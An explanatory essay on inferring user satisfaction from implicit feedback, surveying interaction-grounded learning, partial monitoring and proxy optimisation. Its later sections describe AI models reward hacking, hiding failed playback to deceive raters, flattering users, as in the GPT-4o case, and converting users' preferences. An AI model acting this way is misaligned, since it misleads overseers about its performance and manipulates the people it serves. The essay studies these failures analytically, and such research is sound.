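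The product of two negative factors is also positive, so the learner might choose a policy that is worse than random and a decoder that inverts the feedback. In the catalogue above, listeners replay a random song 30.8% of the time. Playing A and counting replays as satisfaction scores 0.74 − 0.308 = 0.432. Playing B and counting the absence of a replay as satisfaction scores 0.74 − 0.692 = 0.048, so the learner plays A. If half the catalogue were like A, both combinations of policy and decoder would score 0.24, and the learner could choose either.

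The learner would also play A if the second-chance reading were true, but would then satisfy only 20% of listeners. To exclude such cases, Xie and colleagues require the correct pair's score to exceed the true average reward of the bad policy. On the fan reading, the condition holds because 0.432 is more than 0.26. On the second-chance reading, a random song satisfies 74% of listeners and the best song 80%, so the correct pair scores only 0.048 and the condition fails. With only two songs, random choice never does badly enough to meet the condition, because it picks the better song half the time.

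When the assumptions hold, Xie and colleagues prove that the learner's regret grows roughly as T^(2/3) over T rounds. Regret is the reward the best policy would have earned minus the reward the learner earned. Ignoring constants, the learner would lose about 10,000 units of reward over a million rounds, an average of 0.01 units per round, and this average shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

The method was tested on handwritten digits. The learner saw an image of a digit and guessed which digit it was. It then received an image of a one if the guess was right and an image of a zero if it was wrong, but nobody told it what these images meant. After 60,000 examples collected by guessing at random, it identified 82% of new digits. A learner that was told whether each guess was right identified 86%, and one that was given the correct digit every time identified 91%. The first learner could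 learn without being told what the images meant because random guesses are wrong nine times out of ten.

Xie and colleagues prove that a seemingly simpler method, sorting the feedback into groups and then working out which group means success, can fail. Their example has ten versions of the task, one for each digit. In the version for 7, a right guess produces an image of a seven, and a wrong guess produces an image of any of the other nine digits with equal probability. Random guesses are right a tenth of the time, so all ten digits appear equally often in every version, and the feedback alone cannot distinguish the versions. The learner can discover what a seven means only by checking which guesses it follows.

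The independence assumption is too strict for a music service. Drivers skip fewer songs than other listeners, so the same reaction means different things in different contexts. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) weakens the assumption by letting feedback depend on the action as well as the reward. The learner could then account for people replaying dance tracks they love but sitting quietly after sad songs they love, though it would still have to assume that drivers react like other listeners.

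### Listeners who signal differently

By contrast, *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) assumes that people may express satisfaction differently from one another, but that each person expresses it the same way for everything she is shown. It cites a study in which older users clicked on recommendations more than three times as often as younger ones, and another in which people clicked on news articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time.

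Maghakian and colleagues work backwards from a reaction to the action that caused it. Suppose a music service plays one of ten songs at random, so each has a 10% chance. The listener loves one, hates one and is indifferent to the other eight. If she reacts as she does when indifferent, each of those eight songs has a 12.5% chance of being the one that played. If she reacts as she does only to the song she loves, that song's chance rises to 100%. They infer that a listener was not indifferent whenever her reaction more than doubles the probability of the song that played. This rule is valid if random songs leave her indifferent more than half the time and she never gives the same reaction in two different states.

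The song she hates also rises to 100%, so the rule detects a strong response but not whether it was good or bad. A learner that recognises only two states, satisfied and not satisfied, will treat both responses as satisfaction. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems*, a workshop paper by Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, demonstrated this with simulated users who could be satisfied, indifferent or dissatisfied. The two-state learner alternated between pleasing users and annoying them.

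A learner with three states needs some signal that only dissatisfied people give, such as pressing "dislike". In the simulation, dissatisfied users pressed it 20% of the time and otherwise skipped. The three-state learner learned that skips were also bad, and it never optimized for dissatisfaction. When dislikes were rarer, it took longer but still succeeded. A little feedback with a known meaning was therefore enough to interpret the rest, at least for simulated users who never pressed a button by accident.

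In another simulation, 100 users responded with 100 different words. Half the words were good and half were bad, but half the users reversed their meanings. The method separated the good words from the bad, and the users who reversed the meanings from those who didn't. A single reward function for everyone would have been wrong about half the users.

Maghakian and colleagues also built a simulation from the public Facebook posts of five American news outlets. They used the posts' statistics to estimate which posts each outlet's readers would like, and treated the angry reaction as the known sign of dissatisfaction. The three-state learner did well for all five groups of readers. A learner rewarded for comments, as Facebook's ranking had been for a time, increased dissatisfaction in three of the five. Because the simulated readers' satisfaction was an estimate, the test shows only that the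 method can recover a hidden quantity the researchers put there, not that it found what real readers felt.

The test on real people used an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users, which Microsoft Research's *Inferring rewards through interaction* identifies as Windows Spotlight. The two-state learner got 34% more dislikes than the existing system, which used a reward that engineers had designed by hand. The three-state learner got 7% more clicks, 3% more likes and 7% more dislikes than the existing system, but all three differences were small enough to be due to chance. Microsoft Research describes this as outperforming the hand-designed reward, though "matching" would be more accurate. Matching it is still useful, because nobody had to tune the learned reward by trial and error. In a separate comparison, the three-state learner clearly beat a system rewarded for clicks, with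 fewer dislikes and even more clicks.

These personalised methods had no mathematical guarantee until Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, proved that regret can again be limited to growth of order T^(2/3). Their proof covers only two states. It also requires that each listener's chances of satisfaction add up to less than half the number of songs, and that the best song be likely enough to satisfy her. With ten songs whose chances add up to 2, the best must satisfy her more than 2/(10 − 2), or 25%, of the time.

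They also noticed a weakness in the rule that infers a reward as soon as a probability crosses a threshold. The learner has to estimate that probability, and near the threshold a tiny error can change the inferred reward from 0 to 1. They made the inferred reward rise gradually with the probability instead. If the probabilities are right, the new estimate never exceeds the true reward, and it equals the true reward for the best action. In their version of the digit test, a right guess produced the next digit and a wrong guess produced the previous one, so a four meant "right" after a three and "wrong" after a five. The learner reached 90% accuracy with the gradual rule and 89% with the threshold rule, a difference too small to mean much over four runs.

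*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to sessions of several steps with feedback only at the end. Regret then grows as T^(3/4), or about 32,000 units over a million sessions. The proof requires the designer to supply one number, the value of ending in a state where every action is equally good. Some sessions end in such a state, as when the listener has fallen asleep and no song can please or annoy her. Her reactions there are the same whatever the service plays, so they don't reveal how good it is to end up in that state. Zhang and colleagues suggest 0 for failures such as a chatbot that can only answer "I don't know". The right value for a sleeping listener is less obvious, since she may have put the music on to fall asleep.

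Words can carry much more information than clicks. A music service can learn something about thousands of songs from the comment "I love her voice, but not this early." Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) prove in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* that an agent can sometimes learn exponentially faster from feedback in words than from a numerical reward. These proofs also depend on assumptions about how the words relate to the hidden reward.

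### Liking a song without reacting to it

Most listeners who enjoy a song do nothing about it. Chatbots have the same problem, because a user may copy an answer she likes but may also just read it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, model a copy as the product of two hidden variables:

copy = preference × action

Preference is 1 if the user likes the answer, and action is 1 if she is in a position to react to it. She copies the answer only when both are 1. If she doesn't copy it, there are three possible explanations: she liked it but wasn't in a position to react, she disliked it but would have copied a good answer, or she disliked it and wouldn't have copied any answer.

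Wang and colleagues train a reward model by estimating the chance that the user liked an answer she didn't copy, whereas the simplest method counts every such answer as disliked. One network estimates the probability that she likes an answer, and another estimates the probability that she would copy an answer she likes. Suppose these are 60% and 30%. The chance that she copies the answer is 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%, so the chance that she doesn't is 82%. The chance that she likes it but doesn't copy it is 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%. If she doesn't copy it, the chance that she liked it is therefore 42/82, or 51%. The training counts the answer as 51% liked and 49% disliked, updates both networks, and repeats the calculation with their new estimates.

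Wang and colleagues tested this on three collections of chatbot answers with known ratings. They hid the ratings and simulated users who copied some of the good answers. The table shows how much of the variation in the true ratings each reward model explained.

| Collection | Uncopied answers treated as disliked | Best competing method | Wang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 12% | 28% | 31% |
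| UltraFeedback | 15% | 48% | 52% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 55% | 75% | 79% |

A small language model trained with the corrected reward model gave safe responses to 93% of the harmful requests in one benchmark, compared with 84% when trained with the simple one. The correction helps most when reactions are rare. On UltraFeedback, its advantage over the simple method was about 65 percentage points when users copied 10% of the answers they liked, and about 10 points when they copied 90%.

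Wang and colleagues prove that the training objective is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities are correct. That condition is demanding because only the product of the chance of liking and the chance of acting can be estimated from the data. A copy rate of 18% fits a 60% chance of liking and a 30% chance of acting, but it fits 30% and 60% equally well, or 90% and 20%. If the two networks exchanged all their estimates, every predicted copy rate would stay the same. Something other than the data has to separate the two factors, such as the design of the networks or their starting values.

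The simulation was also simpler than real use, because the chance that a user acted depended on whether the answer was good, not on what kind of answer it was. Wang and colleagues point out that people often copy factual answers but rarely copy conversation, however much they enjoy it. A music service would constantly face the same problem. If listeners save pop songs but never the ambient music they love, the method could treat ambient music as disliked. A few survey answers, like those that large platforms already use in their rewards, would help distinguish what users like from what they act on.

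### Four classes of hidden reward

The theory of partial monitoring has a complete answer to how much a learner loses when it can't see its reward, for games with finitely many actions, outcomes and kinds of feedback. The learner knows in advance the loss and feedback for every combination of action and outcome, but it doesn't see the actual outcome or loss. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, finished the proof that all such games fall into four classes. They illustrate these with a spam filter, but a music service also fits.

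Each evening, a listener is in the mood for either lively or calm music. The service can play lively music, play calm music or ask her which she wants. The wrong music gives a loss of 1 and the right music a loss of 0. The log is the same whether or not the music suits her, so the service can learn her mood only by asking. Asking annoys her, which gives a loss of c. Regret is the service's loss minus the loss it would have had by repeating the best single action every evening.

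| Class | How regret grows | Regret after a million evenings, ignoring constants | When the music service is in this class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Not at all | 0 | Asking is free |
| Easy | √T | 1,000 | Asking costs at most 0.5 |
| Hard | T^(2/3) | 10,000 | Asking costs more than 0.5 |
| Hopeless | T | 1,000,000 | The service cannot ask |

The boundary is at 0.5 because a blind guess has an average loss of 0.5 when both moods are equally common. If asking has a smaller loss, it is sometimes the best action anyway, so the service gets its information with little extra loss. Above 0.5, the only reason to ask is to get information. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) distinguishes easy from hard games in the same way, by whether getting information adds a little loss or a lot.

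A rough calculation explains the exponent of 2/3. Asking m questions adds about m to the service's total loss. Its estimate of how often she wants lively music will be off by about 1/√m, which adds about T/√m over T evenings. These two losses are equal when m = T^(2/3). For a million evenings, that means 10,000 questions, an error of about 1% and a loss of about 10,000 from the error. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) confirms that the same four classes apply when the outcomes are random instead of following an arbitrary fixed sequence.

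In a hopeless game, the learner can't tell which action is best however long it plays. The replay example is hopeless if the service makes no further assumptions and can't ask listeners whether they are satisfied. Whichever song it plays more often, on one reading that song satisfies only 20% of listeners and the other would satisfy 80%. The service can limit its loss by playing A and B equally often, which satisfies half the audience on either reading. But it will still lose an average of 0.3 per play compared with always playing the better song, however long it continues.

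Interaction-grounded learning starts from a worse position than partial monitoring because the learner doesn't know what the feedback means. It avoids the hopeless class only by assuming that random actions usually fail. A designer who isn't sure of that assumption should look for an inexpensive way to ask listeners whether they are satisfied, rather than collect more logs.

### Goals and mistakes

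The replay example leaves two readings open. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that human behaviour leaves open vastly more. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases, bad habits and limits. Her behaviour is p(R), so inferring R requires separating it from p.

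Suppose an observer knows exactly what a listener would play in every possible situation. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

- She wants to do exactly what she does, and she always succeeds.
- She wants the opposite of everything she does, and she gets every decision wrong.
- She wants nothing at all, and acts from pure habit.

Every reward function fits her behaviour if we combine it with a suitable planner. This is worse than the usual ambiguities in learning rewards from behaviour. Adding a constant to every reward is harmless because it leaves her preferences unchanged. Watching her in more situations would remove much of the remaining ambiguity if she were ideally rational, but it need not help if she is irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, without assumptions about her planner, an agent that acts on its best guess can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the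 worst possible one.

When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't help here. Each of the three absurd explanations needs barely more code than the behaviour itself. A sensible explanation needs more, because it also has to specify which of the listener's habits are mistakes. Any explanation can also be reversed by combining the opposite reward with a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it is given. The reversed version is almost as short and predicts the same behaviour. The fan and second-chance readings are related in much the same way.

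One objection is that this argument would also count against preferring simple theories in physics, where that preference has worked very well. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws and initial conditions, but the same reasoning could defend a description with no laws, which treats the whole history as one enormous initial condition. Perhaps the sensible explanation of a listener's behaviour is also the simplest, because her wants and biases really do produce it, and any program that reproduced it without them would be longer.

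This objection is a good reply to the claim about length, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments rather than a proof, but it is a weaker reply to the claim about reversed twins. A physicist who only wants predictions can ignore the difference between two theories that predict the same thing, but the difference matters for a service meant to please its listener, which should play more jazz under one explanation and stop playing it under the other.

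Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers need normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that observing behaviour cannot supply. People evidently share many of these, since they often agree about who is being irrational. Some are easy to accept. Nobody seriously thinks that a listener gets every decision wrong, and rejecting that possibility rules out the reversed version of any sensible explanation, in which she wants the opposite and always chooses wrongly. Other assumptions are harder to make, such as whether a listener who usually plays whatever is at the top of the screen likes those songs or can't be bothered to scroll.

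Asking her doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because saying "I enjoyed that" is also behaviour. Her answer is evidence of enjoyment only if the designer assumes that she is trying to tell the truth and usually knows whether she enjoyed something. These are among the safest assumptions about another person, though they are less safe for someone with advanced dementia.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

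Companies often ask people to rate an agent's work, and the raters may not see everything it did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study reinforcement learning from human feedback under this condition in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that raters form beliefs about what happened and prefer, with some randomness, whatever seems better given those beliefs. They prove that, under certain conditions, training always produces an agent that makes its performance look better than it is (deceptive inflation), goes out of its way to make a good impression (overjustification), or does both.

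If a music service's raters read a summary of each evening, an agent can inflate its apparent performance by hiding failed playback from the summary. It can also overjustify by interrupting the music to announce how carefully it chose each song, which impresses the raters but irritates the listener.

Lang and colleagues then suppose that the designer knows what the raters can't see and accounts for it. Sometimes the ratings determine the value of every course of events, apart from a constant added to all of them. In other realistic cases, some ambiguity remains no matter how many ratings the designer collects.

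Suppose, for example, that a summary without complaints leads raters to think there is a 75% chance that the listener enjoyed the evening and a 25% chance that she had gone out. An enjoyed evening has value a, and an evening played to an empty room has value b. If the raters give the summary 7 points, the designer learns only that 0.75a + 0.25b = 7. This fits a = 8 and b = 4, but also a = 9 and b = 1. Suppose another kind of summary leads raters to think both possibilities equally likely, and they give it 6 points. Then 0.5a + 0.5b = 6, and the only solution to both equations is a = 8 and b = 4. Having more raters score only the first kind of summary would not determine a and b.

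The designer must also know the raters' beliefs. If they actually thought enjoyment was 90% likely when they read the first summary, her equations and her solution would be wrong. When possible, showing the raters more of what happened is simpler.

### Acting while the doubt remains

Sometimes the designer has no assumption that determines which reading is correct, but the service still has to play something. Suppose it gives the fan and second-chance readings equal probability. Song A then has an expected satisfaction of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and so does song B. Observing more replays doesn't change this, because they are equally likely under both readings.

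One honest answer from the listener can help the service choose the next song. Suppose it plays A, asks whether she was satisfied, and she says yes. She would say yes with probability 0.8 on the fan reading and 0.2 on the second-chance reading, so the fan reading's probability rises to 0.8. A's expected satisfaction is now 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and B's is 0.32. If she says no, these figures are reversed and the service should play B. Either answer raises the expected satisfaction of the next song by 0.18. If the question annoys her as much as losing one satisfying song, the gain outweighs the annoyance after six more songs. But if she would say yes out of politeness whatever she felt, her answer gives the service no information about her satisfaction.

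This service treats its signals as evidence of a hidden goal, as the evidential reading recommends. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, adds the person's own choices to the problem. It describes a game in which a person and an agent both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. The agent therefore gains by asking when the benefit of an answer outweighs the burden of asking, and the person gains by teaching the agent. For example, a listener who knows that the service can't tell what a replay means can replay only the songs she loves, even if she wouldn't normally bother. Xie and colleagues mention a similar extension of their method, in which the person adjusts her signals to help the learner interpret them.

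The designer's choice of reward is evidence too. In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, the agent doesn't take the reward it was given literally. It asks which true rewards would have led a sensible designer to write that one, considering the situations she had in mind. In symbols,

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(βV)

where V is how much true reward an agent would earn in those situations by following the written reward, and β represents how good the designer is at choosing rewards.

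Suppose the designer tested a reward for finished songs on colleagues wearing headphones. The colleagues finished the songs they enjoyed, so the reward worked well whether she cared about enjoyment or only about finished songs. Her choice of reward therefore doesn't show which she cared about, and the agent gives each possibility a probability of 50%. After launch, the agent finds that it can play music all day in an empty flat, which an agent that took its reward literally would do. This is worth 1 if only finished songs matter and 0 if enjoyment matters, or 0.5 on average. Playing the listener's favourites in the evening is worth 0.8 in either case, so the agent does that instead.

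Doubt alone doesn't always protect the listener. If the empty flat allowed enough finished songs to be worth 2, its average value would be 1 and the agent would choose it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combined their method with cautious planning, which avoids options that would be bad under some plausible reward. An agent that judged each option by its worst case would choose the favourites, which score 0.8, over the empty flat, which scores 0.

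Both methods need a model of how people's behaviour depends on what they want, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to both. They also need a prior that includes the truth. Suppose song A satisfies 40% of listeners and B only 10%, with replays depending mostly on how catchy the chorus is. The agent considers only the fan and second-chance readings. It plays A to 100 listeners and asks each whether they were satisfied, and 40 say yes. The fan reading predicted about 80 and the second-chance reading about 20. Each "no" multiplies the odds in favour of the second-chance reading by 4, and each "yes" divides them by 4, so the odds end up at 4^20, or about a trillion to one. The agent switches to B, expecting it to satisfy 80% of listeners, but it satisfies only 10%.

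The agent may not recover even if it keeps asking. Suppose it asks ten listeners about B and nine say no. These answers favour the fan reading by 4^8, or about 66,000 to one, but the odds before asking were about a trillion to one for the second-chance reading. The agent would still favour the second-chance reading by 17 million to one, and would go on playing B. It would also see little point in asking anyone else, because it would already be almost certain that this reading was correct.

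If the prior had given the truth a probability of just 1%, the 100 answers about A would have favoured it by about 700 to one. But a designer can include only the possibilities she has thought of. For the others, she needs a check that doesn't rely on the agent's probabilities. If B really satisfied 80% of listeners, nine or more complaints out of ten would occur about four times in a million. If she sees that many, she should stop the agent and investigate, even if she doesn't yet know what is wrong with its model.

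## What happens when a stand-in for satisfaction is optimised

A proxy can match satisfaction in every record the designer has and still fail once an agent maximises it. The records show only how the two were related under past services, but the agent will search for anything that raises the proxy, including methods those services never used.

### Song quality and attention hooks

Suppose a music service can put effort into song quality, q, and into attention hooks, h, such as starting the next song before the last one has faded. A negative h means effort spent on the opposite, such as offering to stop the music at bedtime. A service that makes no effort scores 0 on everything, and otherwise

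satisfaction = 3q − h

listening time = q + 3h

If past services used no hooks and differed only in quality, their satisfaction was 3q and their listening time was q, so the two correlated perfectly. More data from the same services would show the same correlation.

Now an agent maximises listening time, with its effort limited so that q² + h² can't exceed 1. It chooses q = 1/√10 and h = 3/√10, which gives a listening time of √10, or about 3.16. Based on the past services, the designer would expect satisfaction to be three times that, about 9.5, but it is 3/√10 − 3/√10 = 0. An agent that maximised satisfaction would choose q = 3/√10 and h = −1/√10, which gives a satisfaction of √10. Its listening time would be 0, so a designer who watched only listening time would think the best possible service was making no effort.

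People really do listen for longer, and nobody has tampered with the log, so this isn't wireheading. The past data couldn't show what hooks do because no service had used them, but a small experiment could have. If the service adds 0.1 of hooks and leaves quality alone, listening time rises by 0.3 and satisfaction falls by 0.1. A survey of enough listeners might detect that fall in satisfaction.

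### Measures that respond to the wrong actions

Employers had this problem long before machine learning. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, models an employer who can't base a worker's pay on the real objective and uses a performance measure instead. Such contracts generally fall short of ideal incentives, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. The size of the shortfall depends on whether the worker's actions change the measure in the same way as they change the objective, so it isn't enough that the two have moved together in the past.

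One of Baker's applications is sales commissions based on revenue. A firm's revenue and profit may have risen and fallen together for years, because demand drove both. A salesperson on commission can still raise revenue with discounts that wipe out the profit.

A simple version of the model fits the music service. Suppose the service pays its product team a bonus of b for each unit of some measure, and effort costs the team (q² + h²)/2. If the measure is listening time, the team chooses q = b and h = 3b. Satisfaction is then 3b − 3b = 0 whatever the bonus, but the effort costs 5b², so the best bonus is zero. If the measure is q + h, the team chooses q = h = b. Satisfaction is then 2b and the effort costs b², so the best bonus is 1, for a net gain of 1. If the service could pay for satisfaction directly, the net gain would be 5.

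All three measures correlate perfectly with satisfaction in the records of the services without hooks. One measure is worthless, one is mediocre and one is ideal, but they differ only in how they respond to hooks.

### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking, but they have struggled to define it. An agent that maximises the opposite of what people want does badly, but this isn't reward hacking because its reward was never a reasonable proxy. An agent with mediocre results isn't obviously reward hacking either. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) handles both cases by comparing the agent with a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving that the designer had in mind when choosing the proxy. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy reaches. Reward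 hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

One simulation has a few self-driving cars among many human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short journey times, because faster traffic means shorter journeys when people drive normally. The self-driving cars optimised for average speed blocked the slip roads, so traffic already on the motorway moved fast while the drivers stuck on the slip roads never arrived.

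The definition leads to a guarantee. If r is the correlation under the base policy, and gains over that policy are in standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. Each combination of situation and action contributes the square of its share of the new policy's time, divided by its share of the old policy's time. χ² is the sum of these contributions minus 1.

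Suppose sessions that run past midnight made up 1% of listening under the old policy and make up 50% under the new one. Then χ² is 0.5²/0.99 + 0.5²/0.01 − 1, or about 24, and its square root is about 4.9. With a correlation of 0.8, the proxy has to rise by more than 0.6 × 4.9, or about 3 standard deviations, for the formula to guarantee that listeners are better off. If late sessions had been only 0.01% of the old listening, the proxy would have to rise by more than about 30 standard deviations. The KL divergence, the penalty most chatbot developers use, is much less sensitive to rare situations. It would grow only from 1.6 to 3.9 between these two cases.

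With a perfect correlation, the required rise is zero. But the theorem covers only policies that limit themselves to actions the base policy sometimes took, so it does not justify the agent that maximised listening time by using hooks, which the past services never used.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward during training. They apply this penalty to both the agent's choices and the situations it reaches, because small changes in choices can add up. In their diabetes simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time looked almost normal but left patients' blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The table shows the median true reward in four simulations, with each penalty at its best strength (higher is better).

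| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, usual KL penalty | Proxy, χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not trained |

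The χ² penalty prevented reward hacking in all four cases and did better than the usual penalty, though only slightly for the chatbot. In the pandemic simulation it still left most of the possible improvement unrealised, because it keeps the system close to its earlier behaviour. For the chatbot, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The researchers didn't train on that model because they found that it could also be hacked with enough optimisation.

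A music service would have trouble copying the method because the researchers chose the strength of each penalty by looking at the true reward, which the service cannot observe. The designer could use the formula to set the strength in advance, but would need to know r, the correlation between the proxy and satisfaction, and can only guess at it from surveys.

### Training a chatbot to be loved

Meta has run something close to the hooks example on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot to earn "love reactions", the heart emoji users can leave on replies. They described hearts as a practical proxy, not a measure of satisfaction, and chose them with some care. When the share of replies a user hearted on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week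 were 8% higher.

Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so the team trained a reward model to predict which replies would. Its scores for ten versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts when real users tried those versions. But none of the ten had been trained to earn hearts, so this result, like the records of the hook-free services, showed how well the proxy worked before anyone optimised it.

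Next, the team trained three versions with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety. They differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

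Both trained versions became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The one with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. This happened because people often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. A goodbye was a sign that a conversation had gone well if the user was ending it, but the chatbot learned to say goodbye even when the user wasn't.

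The reward model did increase hearts, by about 28 per 100,000 replies at the highest weight, but the experiment can't establish whether users were more satisfied. Some surely enjoyed the warmer tone, which helped most in role-play and relationship support. But the fall in helpfulness and the goodbyes suggest that by the end, the extra hearts were weaker evidence of satisfaction than the earlier ones had been.

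### Thumbs up for flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered people and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the behaviour to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Because this was an early assessment and several things had changed at once, the case provides weaker evidence about ratings than Meta's experiment provides about hearts.

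The update is better evidence of how testing can fail. None of OpenAI's tests measured flattery. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released the update because of the users' positive response. Those users were giving the same kind of approval that the new reward signal rewarded, so their reaction couldn't reveal that approval had become a poor guide.

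OpenAI afterwards added tests for flattery, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and committed to blocking a launch over a model's behaviour even when user tests look good. In its first statement, quoted in the company forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also promised changes to training and to the model's standing instructions.

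This problem may get worse as models become more capable. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), larger models flatter users more because they are better at working out what users already believe, not because they know less.

Users' ratings can favour things more harmful than flattery. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that might leave people with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that weren't really their own. In one pattern, users had the chatbot write their romantic messages word for word, and some who sent them later regretted it. Severe cases were rare, with the most common type occurring in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the moderate and severe cases got thumbs-up more often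 than average. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the worrying ones.

Perhaps some of these users want to hand over their decisions, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, and their ratings could accurately reflect what they want. But the users who regretted their messages may also have been pleased when they pressed the button, so we can't distinguish the two groups by an immediate thumbs-up.

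A reward can also favour a detail nobody thought to check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76% of the datasets the company checked, that reward tended to score answers with creature words higher. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 67% of its goblin mentions, so goblins came up roughly 80 times as often in Nerdy answers as in others. The habit then spread to answers where nobody had asked for the personality, partly because the company reused the model's own output as training data.

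The company retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then a newer model was already in training, and it had the habit too. Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to count, but a slight tendency to agree with users could spread in the same way and be much harder to spot.

### When the agent changes the listener

In all these examples, the agent gets a higher score from people as they are, but it could also change people so that they give higher scores. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual model of reinforcement learning to cover this. A person's state of mind at time t, including her preferences, beliefs and moods, is θ_t. The agent's actions can change θ as well as the outside world, and each possible θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The same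 step can therefore be good under her earlier reward function and bad under her later one.

The paper's main example is Bob, who doesn't want a recommender to show him conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who wants nothing else. The original Bob scores the first such recommendation at −100, and the converted Bob scores each later one at +100. An agent that maximises the sum of these scores as they come in will convert him, because that earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps, while leaving him alone earns 0.

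That agent counts each moment as the person finds it at the time, which looks like the natural objective for felt satisfaction. Carroll and colleagues prove that this objective creates a motive to influence people under fairly general conditions. If changing a listener would raise her average enjoyment from 0.8 to 0.9 per song but cause 50 units of misery, the extra enjoyment would make up for the misery after 500 songs. The same reasoning would lead an agent to put her in Nozick's experience machine if it could.

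The paper compares eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converts Bob if it has more than two steps |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts Bob even in one step, because his earlier objections don't count |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Ignores later changes of mind, and can still cause them |
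| Natural shifts | The one she would have had without the agent | Can't help her improve on that, and can still influence her |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the agent must not alter how she develops | Often allows little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Chooses clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer considers correct | The designer has to know which one that is |
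| Unambiguous desirability | Every one she could come to have | Often allows nothing except doing nothing |

The initial-reward objective permits influence, which is surprising because an agent that ignores changes in a person seems to have no reason to cause any. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one wouldn't make him happy. An agent that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He then hates it, but the agent keeps him writing because only his initial ambition counts.

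Making the agent shortsighted doesn't solve the problem either. An agent that looks one step ahead will always choose clickbait, which people click on and then resent. A longer view lets it account for the trust it would lose, but also makes converting Bob worthwhile under real-time rewards.

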